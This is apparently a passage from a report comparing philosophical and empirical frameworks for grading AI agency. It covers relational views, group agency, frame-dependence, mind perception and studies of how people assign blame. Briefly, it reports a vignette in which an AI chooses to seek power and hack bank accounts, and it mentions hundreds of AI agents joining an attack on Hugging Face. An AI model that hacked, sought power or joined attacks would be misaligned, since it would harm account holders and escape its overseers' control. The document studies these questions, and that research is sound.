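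The thesis also describes a "reinforcement cycle of agency", in which endorsement plays a part. In one plausible version, each time a doctor approves the AI's result, the hospital becomes more willing to rely on it. The doctor then gets less practice at judging alone and has less reason to withhold approval next time. The thesis lists diminished human agency among its implications, and this cycle would be one way that could happen. Researchers would need to follow the same doctors for months or years to find out whether it does.

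### If the AI ordered the next test itself

The screening AI in Dattathrani and De's study labels what someone gives it, and medicine has started to move beyond such systems. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* contrasts passive clinical tools, which need a user to start every interaction and interpret every output, with agents that act without prompting and carry out several steps. It reports that Duke Health intends to use agents in cardiology to handle scheduling requests and connect patients to clinical trials. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, health workers described a potential shift from systems that support human thinking to systems that start actions themselves.

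Suppose the screening AI could order follow-up tests. Two designs would allow this, and they would change different agency scores. The simpler one is a fixed rule that orders a mammogram for every patient who scores 4 or 5. A more capable agent might read a patient's record, find that she had a mammogram last month and request those images instead of a new scan. For another patient, it might choose an ultrasound and then check whether she attended. The entries below are judgements about how each version would compare with the original classifier.

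| Dimension | Fixed ordering rule | Agent that chooses the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Unchanged | Higher, because it can use more kinds of information to choose |
| Endorsement | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless it can assess and revise its own reasons |
| Freedom | Almost unchanged | Higher, because nobody has settled the choice beforehand |
| Consciousness | Unchanged | Unchanged, as far as anyone can tell from this |
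| Efficacy | Higher, because the order goes out without a person sending it | Higher, for the same reason |
| Planning | Unchanged | Higher, if it chooses steps for what they make possible later |

The thesis's four dimensions do not include efficacy or planning, and without efficacy the framework would hardly reflect the fixed rule. Yet the rule would matter to patients, because an error in the AI's score would now lead directly to an unnecessary order. Dattathrani and De’ might describe this as greater influence on practice, which they keep separate from agency. Dung would count it as part of the system's agency, as would Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

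The technician's scores might also change. If she used to decide whether to refer a patient, either version would reduce her freedom. If the clinic already required her to refer everyone with a high score, she would lose a task but little choice. The order would also give work to a radiographer, so the AI would be delegating to a person, as Baird and Maruping's theory allows.

A clinic could require a doctor to sign each order before it goes out. The agent would still choose the test, so its freedom and rationality would stay higher than the classifier's. But it could no longer send the order alone, which would reduce its efficacy, at least if the doctor read the orders before signing them.

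## Whether agency belongs to the actor, the group or the observer

When a screening AI chooses a mammogram and a busy doctor signs the order, it is hard to say which of them ordered the test. The frameworks described so far would score the AI and the doctor separately. Some sociologists and information systems researchers think this is a mistake because agency belongs to the combination of doctor, software and clinic. Scoring actors one by one also assumes that we know where one AI system ends and the next begins, and that the score doesn't depend on who assigns it.

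### People and things in combination

Actor-network theory, which the sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop, explains an activity by tracing the network of people, tools, documents and rooms that produces it. For Latour, anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor. *Actor-network theory and ethnography* (MacLeod, Cameron and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medical schools with more than one campus, which installed videoconferencing in their lecture theatres to meet an accreditation standard and make teaching comparable everywhere. Students at the distant campus informally chose spokespeople who were comfortable with the technology, and turned off the microphone to discuss questions among themselves. Some students at the host campus kept their questions until after class. Nobody had planned any of this, and a researcher who studied only the lecturers' teaching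 skills could easily have missed it.

According to the theory, the videoconferencing system had agency because it helped to bring these habits about, which doesn't mean that it wanted anything. MacLeod and colleagues concede that a thermometer does not jump into a patient's mouth and decide whether she has a fever. Under the theory's principle of symmetry, researchers should pay attention to people and things alike, without assuming that they are identical. Since "agency" here has nothing to do with intention or free will, a follower of Davidson could accept the whole account of the lectures and use a word other than "agency". The theory's contribution is the claim that you can't explain what happened in the lectures by listing the properties of each participant.

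Actor-network theory is one of several approaches known as sociomateriality. These approaches hold that the separation between the human and the material is artificial, and that researchers learn less if they give people priority. In one strong version, people and technology are "entangled", which leaves no separate agencies to measure. *Sociomateriality as a Lens for Design* (Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma, 2012) explains the metaphor with a knot. Two ropes knotted together can be untied with enough patience, but the entanglement view treats people and technology as a single rope.

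They think this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to improve a workplace. They cite Bratteteig and Verne's study of the Norwegian tax agency, where an online tool for estimating their tax frustrated citizens. If the tool, the tax rules and the citizens are inseparable, nobody can say which part to redesign, and Bratteteig and Verne suggest that a citizen who sees it this way may give up.

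Leonardi's alternative is imbrication, a term he takes from Greek and Roman roofs, on which curved tiles overlap flat ones. The tiles keep the rain out together, but a builder can still replace one. Similarly, human agency (the ability to form goals and realise them) and material agency (what a technology does outside its users' full control) interlock in a working practice without merging. People tend to change a technology when they feel that it constrains them, and to change how they work with one another when they see that it allows something new. Each change affects which constraints and possibilities they notice next.

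Leonardi developed the idea at an American car manufacturer, where he followed CrashLab, a program that helped analysts simulate collisions. Guth (2013), in *Paul M. Leonardi, Car Crashes Without Cars*, describes how two groups responded to the program. Trainers told analysts in the car department that CrashLab would make them more efficient, but this didn't match their experience, and they came to see it as inefficient. Analysts in the truck department heard only that the change was inevitable. This message was vague enough for them to try various uses, and they eventually combined CrashLab with other software and reorganised much of their work around it.

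CrashLab would get the same score on any of the scales in the earlier sections whichever department used it, so we could not have predicted the difference from its score. But the comparison also depends on treating the software and the analysts as separate, because otherwise we couldn't say that the software was the same and the people's expectations differed. That seems a good reason to prefer imbrication to entanglement. Guth objects that Leonardi does not explain how people's intentions become material agency when they design a tool, which is the part that matters most for AI.

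### The case for a relational view of AI

Kuss and Meske (2025), in *From Entity to Relation*, reviewed 295 journal articles from information systems and neighbouring fields and found three main conceptions of agency: inherent, behavioural and relational. Judging by the names, inherent agency is a property of the actor itself, as in the standard conception, and behavioural agency is shown in what the actor does, as in Franklin and Graesser's definition. Relational agency emerges from interactions between people and technology. Kuss and Meske argue that the relational view could help with conceptual problems that the other two face, but that AI researchers have underused it because its metaphysics is difficult.

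AI systems have become more capable and work with less human oversight, which makes it harder to treat people and technology as fixed, separate entities. But the same change could equally lead someone to grade the AI as an actor in its own right. Counting articles can't settle where agency belongs either, since it measures which conceptions researchers use and not which of them is right.

*Agents Without Agency* challenges scoring more directly. It argues that agency is inseparable from social accountability, and rejects the assumption, common in AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. A payroll clerk who underpays someone has to explain herself to that person and to her manager, and her explanation affects how they treat her afterwards. An AI agent can write an equally good explanation, but it has no standing among colleagues to lose. If accountability is part of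 agency, working longer without supervision does not in itself give an AI more agency.

Another argument is practical and doesn't depend on the metaphysics. Soltanzadeh (2024), in *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*, points to automation bias, people's tendency to rely on an algorithm's output even when their own senses contradict it, and to deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people hand over to machines. A radiologist who can catch nearly all of a classifier's mistakes on her first day may catch far fewer after two years of working with it. Separate scores for the radiologist and the classifier, however accurate, would then overestimate the pair's performance.

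Soltanzadeh adds that a person's ability to reason always comes with other capacities, such as getting tired, frightened or bored. A rule that requires a human supervisor is based on the assumption that reasoning will determine what the supervisor does, but often it won't.

### Liability and the problem of ever-larger groups

Soltanzadeh agrees that agency depends on relationships but rejects the conclusion that only combinations can have it. The law has to attribute liability for wrongdoing to individuals, and it can't do so if no individual ever acts.

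A relational theorist could answer that explaining an accident and assigning liability are different tasks. An investigator can trace a crash to the road, the weather, the car and the driver together, and a court can still hold the driver liable because only she had a duty to slow down. Courts also hold companies liable, so the law is less individualistic than the objection implies. But a strict relational theory can't support this answer, because it doesn't allow the court to single out the driver as someone who did something.

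Soltanzadeh's other objection to the view that only combinations act is harder to answer. Suppose a soldier watches a radar screen for incoming missiles. On this view, the agent is the soldier with her radar. But they belong to a unit with a commander and an anti-missile system, the unit belongs to an army, and the army has allies. Each time we find a larger combination, the smaller one stops being an agent, until only the largest is left. Soltanzadeh instead allows agency at every level at once, so that the radar, the soldier, the pair and the unit are all agents.

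Soltanzadeh argues that something is an agent because of its impact, but that this impact must play a part in the lives of the people who attribute the agency. This condition rules out an asteroid that hits a planet in another galaxy. A die is an agent when someone rolls it to decide what to wear. An alien hermit who spends his days in deep thought is not an agent for us, since nothing he does affects us.

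More impact means a higher degree of agency, and Soltanzadeh lists six channels through which an entity can have it:

- Goal setting: a doctor decides that a patient needs surgery.
- Sensation: a scanner supplies the images.
- Evaluation: a radiologist or an algorithm works out what the images mean.
- Action: a surgeon operates.
- Design: engineers determine what the scanner can do and how people have to use it.
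- Regulation: managers and lawmakers set the rules that everyone follows.

People traditionally assume that whoever sets the goals has the most agency, but Soltanzadeh thinks AI can reverse this. On this view, a diagnostic system has more agency than a specialist who just follows its recommendations, even though she formally makes the decision. The system's agency depends on people relying on it, so it can disappear suddenly. If one doctor relies on an ultrasound machine and another ignores it, the machine is an agent only for the first, although it produces the same images for both.

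### Agency as impact in the pay run

A payroll program that serves 4,000 employees ranks high by this standard. It evaluates by turning hours into wages and acts by sending the money. It probably has more agency than a manager who approves each run without looking, and much more than a clerk who corrects one timesheet. If the company ran a second copy on the same data as a trial and nobody used the results, that copy would have no agency.

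An impact is always a difference from some alternative, and the theory doesn't specify which. The payroll program has a huge impact compared with having no program, because 4,000 people would go unpaid without it. Its impact is zero compared with a rival product that applies the same tax tables, since everyone would receive the same amount. The clerk's decision about the missing timesheet affects only one person, but a different clerk might well have decided differently.

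The comparison with a replacement is more useful for finding out whose choices shaped the result. By that comparison, much of the impact belongs to the tax authority, the managers who set the wages and the programmers. Soltanzadeh can include them through his channels of regulation and design, but he gives no rule for dividing the impact between them and the program. It's therefore unclear how much of the score reflects the program itself and how much reflects their choices.

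Soltanzadeh's theory doesn't settle who is liable either. It counts dice as agents, so being an agent can't be enough to make something liable, and he leaves the exact connection between agents and bearers of responsibility for later research. His theory does at least let a court consider individuals, unlike the theory that only combinations act.

The screening clinic would learn more by recording impact separately, as Dattathrani and De' do with influence on practice. Two identical classifiers have the same abilities even if everyone obeys one and ignores the other, so if the one they obey causes harm, the clinic should look at how the staff use it before looking for a better classifier.

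### The model, its tools or many copies

The coding agent has appeared throughout as a single actor, but at least four things could be the agent.

| Candidate | What it includes | How this affects its profile |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained numbers that turn text into text | No efficacy on Dung's scale |
| The model with its tools | Also the command line, the instructions and the permission settings | Efficacy and autonomy depend on the tools and settings |
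| One running copy | The model and tools at work on one job, with a record of that job | Its goal and memory may last only until the job is done |
| Several copies together | The copies, whatever they share, and any program that coordinates them | It may plan and remember more than any single copy |

Most of the earlier ratings were for a model with its tools. Companies usually buy the two together, and the combination is a sensible unit for deciding how much to supervise. But a developer tracing the source of an unwanted behavior will look at the model itself, since the same behavior may appear in every product built on it.

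Counting agents is also difficult. Suppose a company uses 20 copies of one model to check 4,000 timesheets, 200 each. If two copies check the same timesheet and agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two clerks, because both copies learned the same things and may make the same mistake. In that respect they are more like one checker looking twice. But each copy has its own timesheets and notes, and one can fail while the others continue.

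The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a way to decide whether the 20 copies also form a single larger agent. In their 2011 book *Group Agency* they argue that organisations can be agents in their own right. Their conditions are the same for a group as for a person:

1. It has states that represent how things are.
2. It has states that represent how it would have things be.
3. It can process both and act on them, so that it intervenes when the world doesn't match what it is aiming for.

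An agent must also be reasonably consistent, which is harder for a group than it sounds. For example, three copies might have to decide whether a payment is correct, which requires both the hours and the hourly rate to be correct.

| | Are the hours correct? | Is the rate correct? | Is the payment correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
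| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy is consistent, but the majority accepts the hours and the rate while rejecting the payment that follows from them. A group that decided every question by majority vote could not act sensibly on its own views. One solution is to vote only on the hours and the rate, and derive the payment from those answers. The group then approves the payment although two of its three members think it is wrong. List and Pettit take such results to show that a group's attitude need not match what most of its members think about the same question. This is part of their case for treating the group as an agent with attitudes of its own.

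Twenty copies working through separate piles of timesheets do not meet these conditions. They have similar goals, but nothing represents the state of the whole job, and if one copy crashes, its 200 timesheets remain unchecked. If the company adds a shared record and a procedure for reassigning unfinished work, there is a fairly good case for group agency, because the collection then represents the job's progress, aims to finish the job and makes up for failures. Exchanging messages is not sufficient for group agency, because Rammert's train brakes would then qualify too.

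According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Such a count treats each running copy as one agent, and it is not enough to determine whether to describe the copies as hundreds of agents, one model that did the same thing hundreds of times, or a group with its own aims.

On List and Pettit's account, a group and its members can all be agents, as with a payroll department and its clerks. The members need not be human or even very capable. A group of simple programs could meet the conditions for agency if its organisation made up for what the programs lacked individually. The group would then score much higher than any of its programs, and a regulator who tested each program separately would miss the group's agency.

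### The argument that agency depends on a frame

If there are several ways to draw the line around an AI agent, there may be no single fact about how much agency it has. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general claim that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices that the observer has to make first.

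"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" uses a definition that comes largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. A system has agency if it is an individual distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. The paper argues that an observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of these four conditions.

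Attributing agency first requires a boundary between the agent and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who may treat it as part of herself when she feels her way with it and as an object when she examines it. In a learning system built on a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers and count the rest as environment. Abel and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Nan Jiang showing that important properties of a learning agent, including which policy is best for it, can change with the boundary.

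Next, the observer has to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Drawing this distinction exactly requires a causal model, and someone has to choose the model's variables. Kenton and colleagues use such models to test whether a system would adapt, and they acknowledge that their method can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.

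An old objection to attributing goals is that any behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal. The objection has a formal version in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a system's goal from its behaviour. If a system values every outcome at zero, every action is optimal, so this goal fits any behaviour. To rule it out, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

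Finally, an observer must decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A payroll program deducts more tax when an employee earns more. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change, because the same timesheet always produces the same payslip. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on such choices, because it requires all four properties and each depends on a choice.

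### A reply to frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues conclude that *any* measurement of agency depends on a frame, but their premises don't establish this for every system. They claim that two plausible sets of variables give different results about the source of action in some cases, about adaptation in many systems, and about goals in nearly all. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof and no exact definition of a frame.

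Measurements in physics also depend on the frame of reference, but some facts are the same in every frame. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but whether the train hits the buffers does not depend on the frame. Some facts about agency may also hold in every frame. The technician is probably an agent in any frame that someone has a reason to use, and a rock is an agent only in a very odd one. The thermostat, the chat model and perhaps the coding agent fall between these two and are disputed.

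"Arbitrary", the word Abel and colleagues use for the observer's choices, also doesn't fit most actual choices.

 

A clinic should exclude the ordering system from the AI's boundary if it wants to know what will happen when that system is disconnected, but include it if it wants to know what patients will experience. Abel and colleagues do not yet know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but they suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them is not arbitrary.

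Experiments can narrow the choice of goal further. If a bank introduces a fee, the goal of paying people their full wages predicts that a clerk will raise her payments to cover it. The zero goal can't predict this, although it fits any merely observed behaviour. Abel and colleagues themselves note that behaviour does not settle which goal an agent has "without intervention".

Their argument is still an objection to any score that doesn't state its frame. "The coding agent has high autonomy" could be true of the model with its tools but false of the model alone. Depending on a frame in this way differs from Soltanzadeh's view that an entity is an agent only for people whose lives it affects, because two observers on different continents can adopt the same frame and should then get the same result.

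### Who seems to have a mind

Psychologists have separately studied how much agency people see in different beings, whether or not they are right. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. The surveys covered 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, adults, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a five-point scale. They compared them on either one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one personal judgement, such as which character they liked more.

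The researchers then found that the ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups. They called these Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and Agency, which included self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. People rated adult humans high on both, and God high on Agency but low on Experience. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* reports that people gave the robot moderate Agency and low Experience. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* adds that the robot ranked below adult humans on both, by a wider margin on Experience.

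The more Agency people attributed to a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for Experience). Their reluctance to harm a character was more closely correlated with Experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for Agency). So people may be ready to blame a machine even if they don't believe it can suffer.

The two dimensions are less separate than this suggests. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and Agency for another 8, and Consciousness belonged almost equally to both. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* favours a single dimension. The study also used only 13 characters, so choosing a different robot or adding a second god might have changed the result.

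In this survey, "agency" means a group of mental capacities and does not include efficacy or freedom from supervision. Kismet's description probably influenced its score, because respondents read that the robot perceives social signals and delivers "his own signals" in return.

Observers also differed. Gray and colleagues found that Republicans saw less Agency in the robot than Democrats did, and that people with stronger religious beliefs saw less in the chimpanzee and the dog. These differences could be due to chance, because the researchers made 234 such comparisons and found 23 statistically significant, when about 12 would be expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

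### How an AI's autonomy changes the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested more directly how an AI's freedom affects people's judgements. British and American participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the AI and its user had each caused the loss and how much each was to blame. Three groups of just over 50 people read different versions, with these average ratings:

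| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency: the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium agency: the user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High agency: the AI decides to seek power and to hack accounts for money | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

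People saw the AI as more of a cause when it had chosen the method, although it does the hacking in all three versions. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy. But the user also changes, from someone who orders a crime to someone who makes an innocent request, so the fall in the user's ratings may have little to do with the AI. The rise in the AI's ratings is better evidence for their explanation, although it too could reflect whose idea the crime was.

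Going from medium to high agency made no significant difference. An AI that invents its own goal is far more autonomous by most of the scales in this report, and the participants hardly reacted to it. They seem to have cared about who chose the illegal act and not about autonomy in general. (The paper's sample sizes for this study are also slightly inconsistent, since it reports recruiting 159 people and analysing 162.)

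Another study swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts. Participants gave the person who obeyed a causal rating of 84, compared with 62 for an AI that obeyed the same order. They also rated a human who gave the order as more of a cause (82) than an AI that gave it (56). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able to depart from its instructions. The payroll clerk who breaks her script to help an employee with his rent is exercising that ability.

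Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but barely changed those for the AI. People did not treat the AI's autonomy as an excuse for its developer. They rated the developer, which had only skipped the safety tests, as about as much of a cause as an AI that had chosen to hack the accounts.

In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency version, the tool's causal rating was 78 and the language model's was 69. The user's rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story presented the AI as one system, although the user made the same innocent request in both cases. The two studies had different participants, who all judged a short fictional story, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a courtroom. Still, the result suggests that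 a company could make its customers seem less or more responsible just by changing how many parts it says its product has.

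## Comparing whole profiles and where the gradings disagree

Two frameworks can give an AI system very different profiles, even when everyone agrees on what counts as one system. A coding agent that waits for someone to give it a task has no autonomy by Dung's wording, because it never starts anything itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably put the same agent at level 3 of 5 for autonomy, because it works through long series of actions without step-by-step guidance. The gradings differ because the frameworks use "autonomy" for different properties, not because they disagree about how the agent behaves.

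### Five frameworks in one table

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) describe each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions. They name seven capacities, each of which can vary continuously. A sponge larva is near the low end. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but nothing inside the sand directs it.

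*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) uses eight dimensions with four levels each. The table matches dimensions across five frameworks by what they cover, even where their names differ. The entries for Dattathrani and De’ are the most tentative.

| What varies | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Dattathrani and De’ | Wissuchek and Zschech | Chai and Railton |
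|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | None | None | Goal-directedness |
| Choosing between actions | Part of goal-directedness | Part of autonomy | Freedom, perhaps rationality | Part of reasoning | Expectation, decision-making |
| Planning | Planning | Part of goal complexity | Perhaps part of rationality | Reasoning | Planning and self-monitoring |
| Acting without direction | Autonomy | Autonomy | Part of freedom | Operation | Autonomy |
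| Learning | Part of autonomy | None | None | Self-improvement | Learning |
| Affecting the world | Efficacy | Efficacy | None | Interactivity | None |
| Range of tasks | None | Generality | None | Part of knowledge scope | None |
| Perceiving and remembering | None | None | None | Perception, contextualisation | Representation |
| Having reasons of one's own | Intentionality | None | Endorsement | None | None |
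| Following norms | None | None | None | Normative alignment | None |
| Consciousness | None | None | Consciousness | None | None |

The gaps matter when someone compares two systems. Dung's framework can't distinguish a machine that only plays chess from one that also drafts contracts, if they are equal in other respects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework would give the same profile to a system that learns from its mistakes and one that repeats them, as long as both handle the same tasks equally well. Chai and Railton have no dimension for the size of an actor's effects, so a trading program gets the same score whether it trades ten shares or ten million. Wissuchek and Zschech don't grade goals, although their definition of agency includes being guided by goals.

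Some of these gaps are deliberate. Chai and Railton treat self-reflection, episodic memory and regulating one's behaviour by norms as additions that more sophisticated agents have. They also leave open whether an AI system would need consciousness or emotion to solve as wide a range of problems as people do.

Whether the frameworks conflict depends on what they are for. Dung says one can read his account as a claim about the nature of agency or as a tool for comparing systems. Two frameworks can't both be right about what agency is if one includes acting for reasons and the other excludes it, but as tools they can differ in this way without either being wrong.

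### One word, several properties

Dung makes learning part of high autonomy, so a robot's autonomy may fall if an engineer switches off its ability to learn, even though nobody gives it more instructions. Chai and Railton list learning separately and define autonomy as using the other six capacities without outside control or intervention. By that definition, the robot has lost one capacity but uses the rest as independently as before.

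However, Chai and Railton don't keep the two completely separate. They say that models that generalise beyond the data people gave them have "a degree of autonomy". They then discuss AlphaZero, which became better at chess and Go as its developers removed human input and let it learn by playing against itself. Dung includes learning for a similar reason, which is that built-in behaviour leaves the designer in control.

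Bent separates learning from autonomy by when each one helps. A drone that flies around an unexpected obstacle shows autonomy, because it deals with the problem at once. If it takes a better route the next day because of what happened, it has learned. A drone could easily do one without the other.

"Learning" is also ambiguous. Wissuchek and Zschech give a score of 0 for self-improvement to any system whose parameters never change after deployment, so a cancer classifier with fixed parameters gets no credit for having learned from a million scans. Under Dung's wording, it could get some credit for that training if it were able to start acting on its own.

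Their "operation" dimension is also a poor measure of autonomy, because it grades when a system runs. A thermostat runs continuously and scores 2. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, runs only in separate sessions and scores 1, although it decides for itself how to investigate a question.

### How Wissuchek and Zschech built their eight dimensions

Wissuchek and Zschech based their definition on Floridi and Sanders's three criteria and an account of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues. It has four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity, which here means that goals guide the system's behaviour. They then drew 21 features from twelve recent overviews of AI agents and used them to describe an "ideal type", an imaginary system with the most extreme form of each of ten dimensions.

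Next they reduced the ten dimensions to seven. They merged self-evaluation with reasoning, and the range of available actions with interactivity. They dropped memory as a separate dimension because they wanted levels that exclude one another, and a system can have short-term and long-term memory at once. They grade each remaining dimension as 0 (non-agentic), 1 (basic), 2 (sophisticated) or 3, which they reserve for speculative systems with something like general intelligence.

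To evaluate the framework, the researchers asked Deep Research to find and rate existing AI systems, criticise the framework and suggest improvements. It rated 43 systems and went through several rounds of revision while the researchers checked its reasoning. Its main suggestion became the eighth dimension, normative alignment, which grades how far a system takes ethical, social and procedural norms into account.

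Wissuchek and Zschech are encouraged that the framework otherwise changed little, and that normative alignment had already come up in an earlier test run. But the earlier run used the same AI system, so the agreement between the runs is weak support. The researchers also say they couldn't verify every citation Deep Research produced. A more informative test would have had several people rate the same systems independently and compared the levels they chose.

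Wissuchek and Zschech themselves later rated the February 2025 versions of four systems, including Deep Research. It scored 2 out of 3 on normative alignment, the dimension it had suggested. That rating may well be fair, but they acknowledge that normative alignment was hard to assess because developers don't fully disclose how they build their models.

### Four profiles from 2025

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published the following profiles in April 2025. All four systems are older than that, so the profiles are now mainly of historical interest.

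| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo's self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo gets a higher grade for autonomy than one might expect of a program that only plays a board game. It chooses its moves without supervision, but people have to start and end the games and deal with technical problems. Waymo's car gets a higher autonomy grade than AlphaGo because it handles traffic by itself, though it may ask a person for help in unusual situations. Its goal complexity equals that of Claude with tools because it has to balance safety, speed and the passenger's comfort.

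A current coding agent would most likely differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autonomy. With automatic approval, it can complete a whole job in a well-tested project without input, which arguably meets the wording of A.4. Its efficacy depends on what its owner connects it to. An agent confined to a copy of the code reaches E.3 at most, while one that can change a hospital's live systems might reach E.4.

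The coding agent's goal complexity would probably remain at GC.4, even though models can now finish much longer tasks. The only higher level requires an agent to generate its own goals without limit, and finishing a longer task for someone else doesn't meet that requirement. Much of the progress since 2024 would therefore not appear in the profile. Generality may also stay at G.3, although it is arguably G.4 if we rate everything the underlying model can do rather than just its coding work.

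Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect profiles to change in this way. They suggest that better reasoning raises autonomy and goal complexity, and that memory raises goal complexity because it lets the agent pursue something over time. They also ask when an agent has changed so much that it is a different agent, and recommend reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them. A company that adds a payment tool to its coding agent should at least check whether the old profile still applies.

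### When one actor has more agency

According to Dung, "System A has higher agency than system B" can mean two things. The speaker may have one dimension in mind, such as planning, and should then name it. Taken literally, the statement is true if A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools dominates ChatGPT-3.5, because it is higher on three dimensions and equal on generality. Claude and Waymo's car both dominate AlphaGo. Claude has more generality than the car but less autonomy and efficacy, so neither dominates the other. One system dominates the other in only three of the table's six pairs.

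Adding dimensions makes dominance rarer, because the weaker system may score higher on one of the new ones. A framework with eight dimensions can describe systems in more detail than one with four, but it will often let us rank fewer of them by overall agency.

The scores below compare a coding agent that picks up bug reports by itself and a person with locked-in syndrome on Dung's five dimensions. The scores are invented and range from 0 to 4.

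| | Coding agent | Person with locked-in syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 3 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 0 |
| Planning | 3 | 4 |
| Intentionality | 1 | 4 |
| Total, equal weights | 13 | 15 |
| Total, efficacy counted twice | 16 | 15 |
| Total, equal weights, level 3 relabelled 3.9 | 16.6 | 15.9 |

Neither profile dominates the other, because the person scores higher on three dimensions and the agent on one. The person's total is two points higher if all dimensions count equally, but the agent's is higher if efficacy counts double. With a weight of *w* on efficacy, the agent's total is 10 + 3*w* and the person's is 15, so the agent's is higher when *w* is greater than 5/3.

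Weighting all five dimensions equally doesn't settle whether the person or the agent has more agency either. The person scores higher with the original numbering, but the agent scores higher in the last row, where level 3 is relabelled 3.9, because it has four 3s and the person has only one. The new label is still between 2 and 4, so every ranking on every dimension stays the same.

The levels are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distance between levels, just as finishing positions in a race don't show how far apart the runners were. Adding levels together treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and to any step on another dimension, but nobody has measured those distances for agency.

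Dominance doesn't depend on the weights or the labels. Suppose a technician scores 4, 3, 4, 4 and 4. She scores at least as high as both the agent and the person on every dimension, and higher than each of them on at least one, so her total is higher with any positive weights and any labels that keep the levels in order. If neither of two actors dominates the other, someone can choose weights that favour either one.

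### Sums that researchers already use

Wissuchek and Zschech do add up levels. To simplify their framework, they group four dimensions under "cognitive agency" and four under "environmental agency". A system counts as high on either if it has at least 6 points out of 12. Their ratings give these totals:

| System | Cognitive | Environmental | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | 4 | 2 | Simple agent |
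| Deep Research | 7 | 3 | Research agent |
| Copilot Agents | 5 | 6 | Task agent |
| Operator | 8 | 6 | Complex agent |

Microsoft's Copilot Agents, which automate repeated office tasks, would be classed as complex agents if they broke a task into subgoals, because that would raise their reasoning score from 0 to 1. Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, would be classed as a research agent if its environmental score were one point lower.

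By the same wording, a thermostat probably gets 5 points for environmental agency. It perceives one kind of input (1), operates a heater (1), runs continuously (2) and responds to a current reading (1). That score is higher than Deep Research's and one point short of "high". Wissuchek and Zschech offer this simplified version as an illustration, and the full eight-dimensional profile would clearly show how a thermostat differs from Deep Research.

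Dattathrani's thesis also combines dimensions into an overall degree of agency, but it uses fuzzy-set values between 0 and 1 instead of levels. A researcher still has to decide whether 0.5 for endorsement counts as much as 0.5 for freedom, even though these values look more precise than levels.

A sum can also be hidden inside one dimension, as in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy level, which in effect adds points for control to points for the kind of environment. Their diagrams create a similar problem. Each profile is drawn as a four-sided figure, and readers will naturally compare the areas, which depend on how the dimensions are arranged. With the axes at right angles, AlphaGo's figure has an area of 5 if autonomy is opposite goal complexity, but 6 if autonomy is opposite either of the other dimensions.

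Chai and Railton say it is a challenge to combine several measures into one measure of overall progress. They add that groups of agents can produce effects that don't appear when evaluators test each agent alone, so even a good overall measure of each agent could miss something important about the group.

### A single score for a regulator

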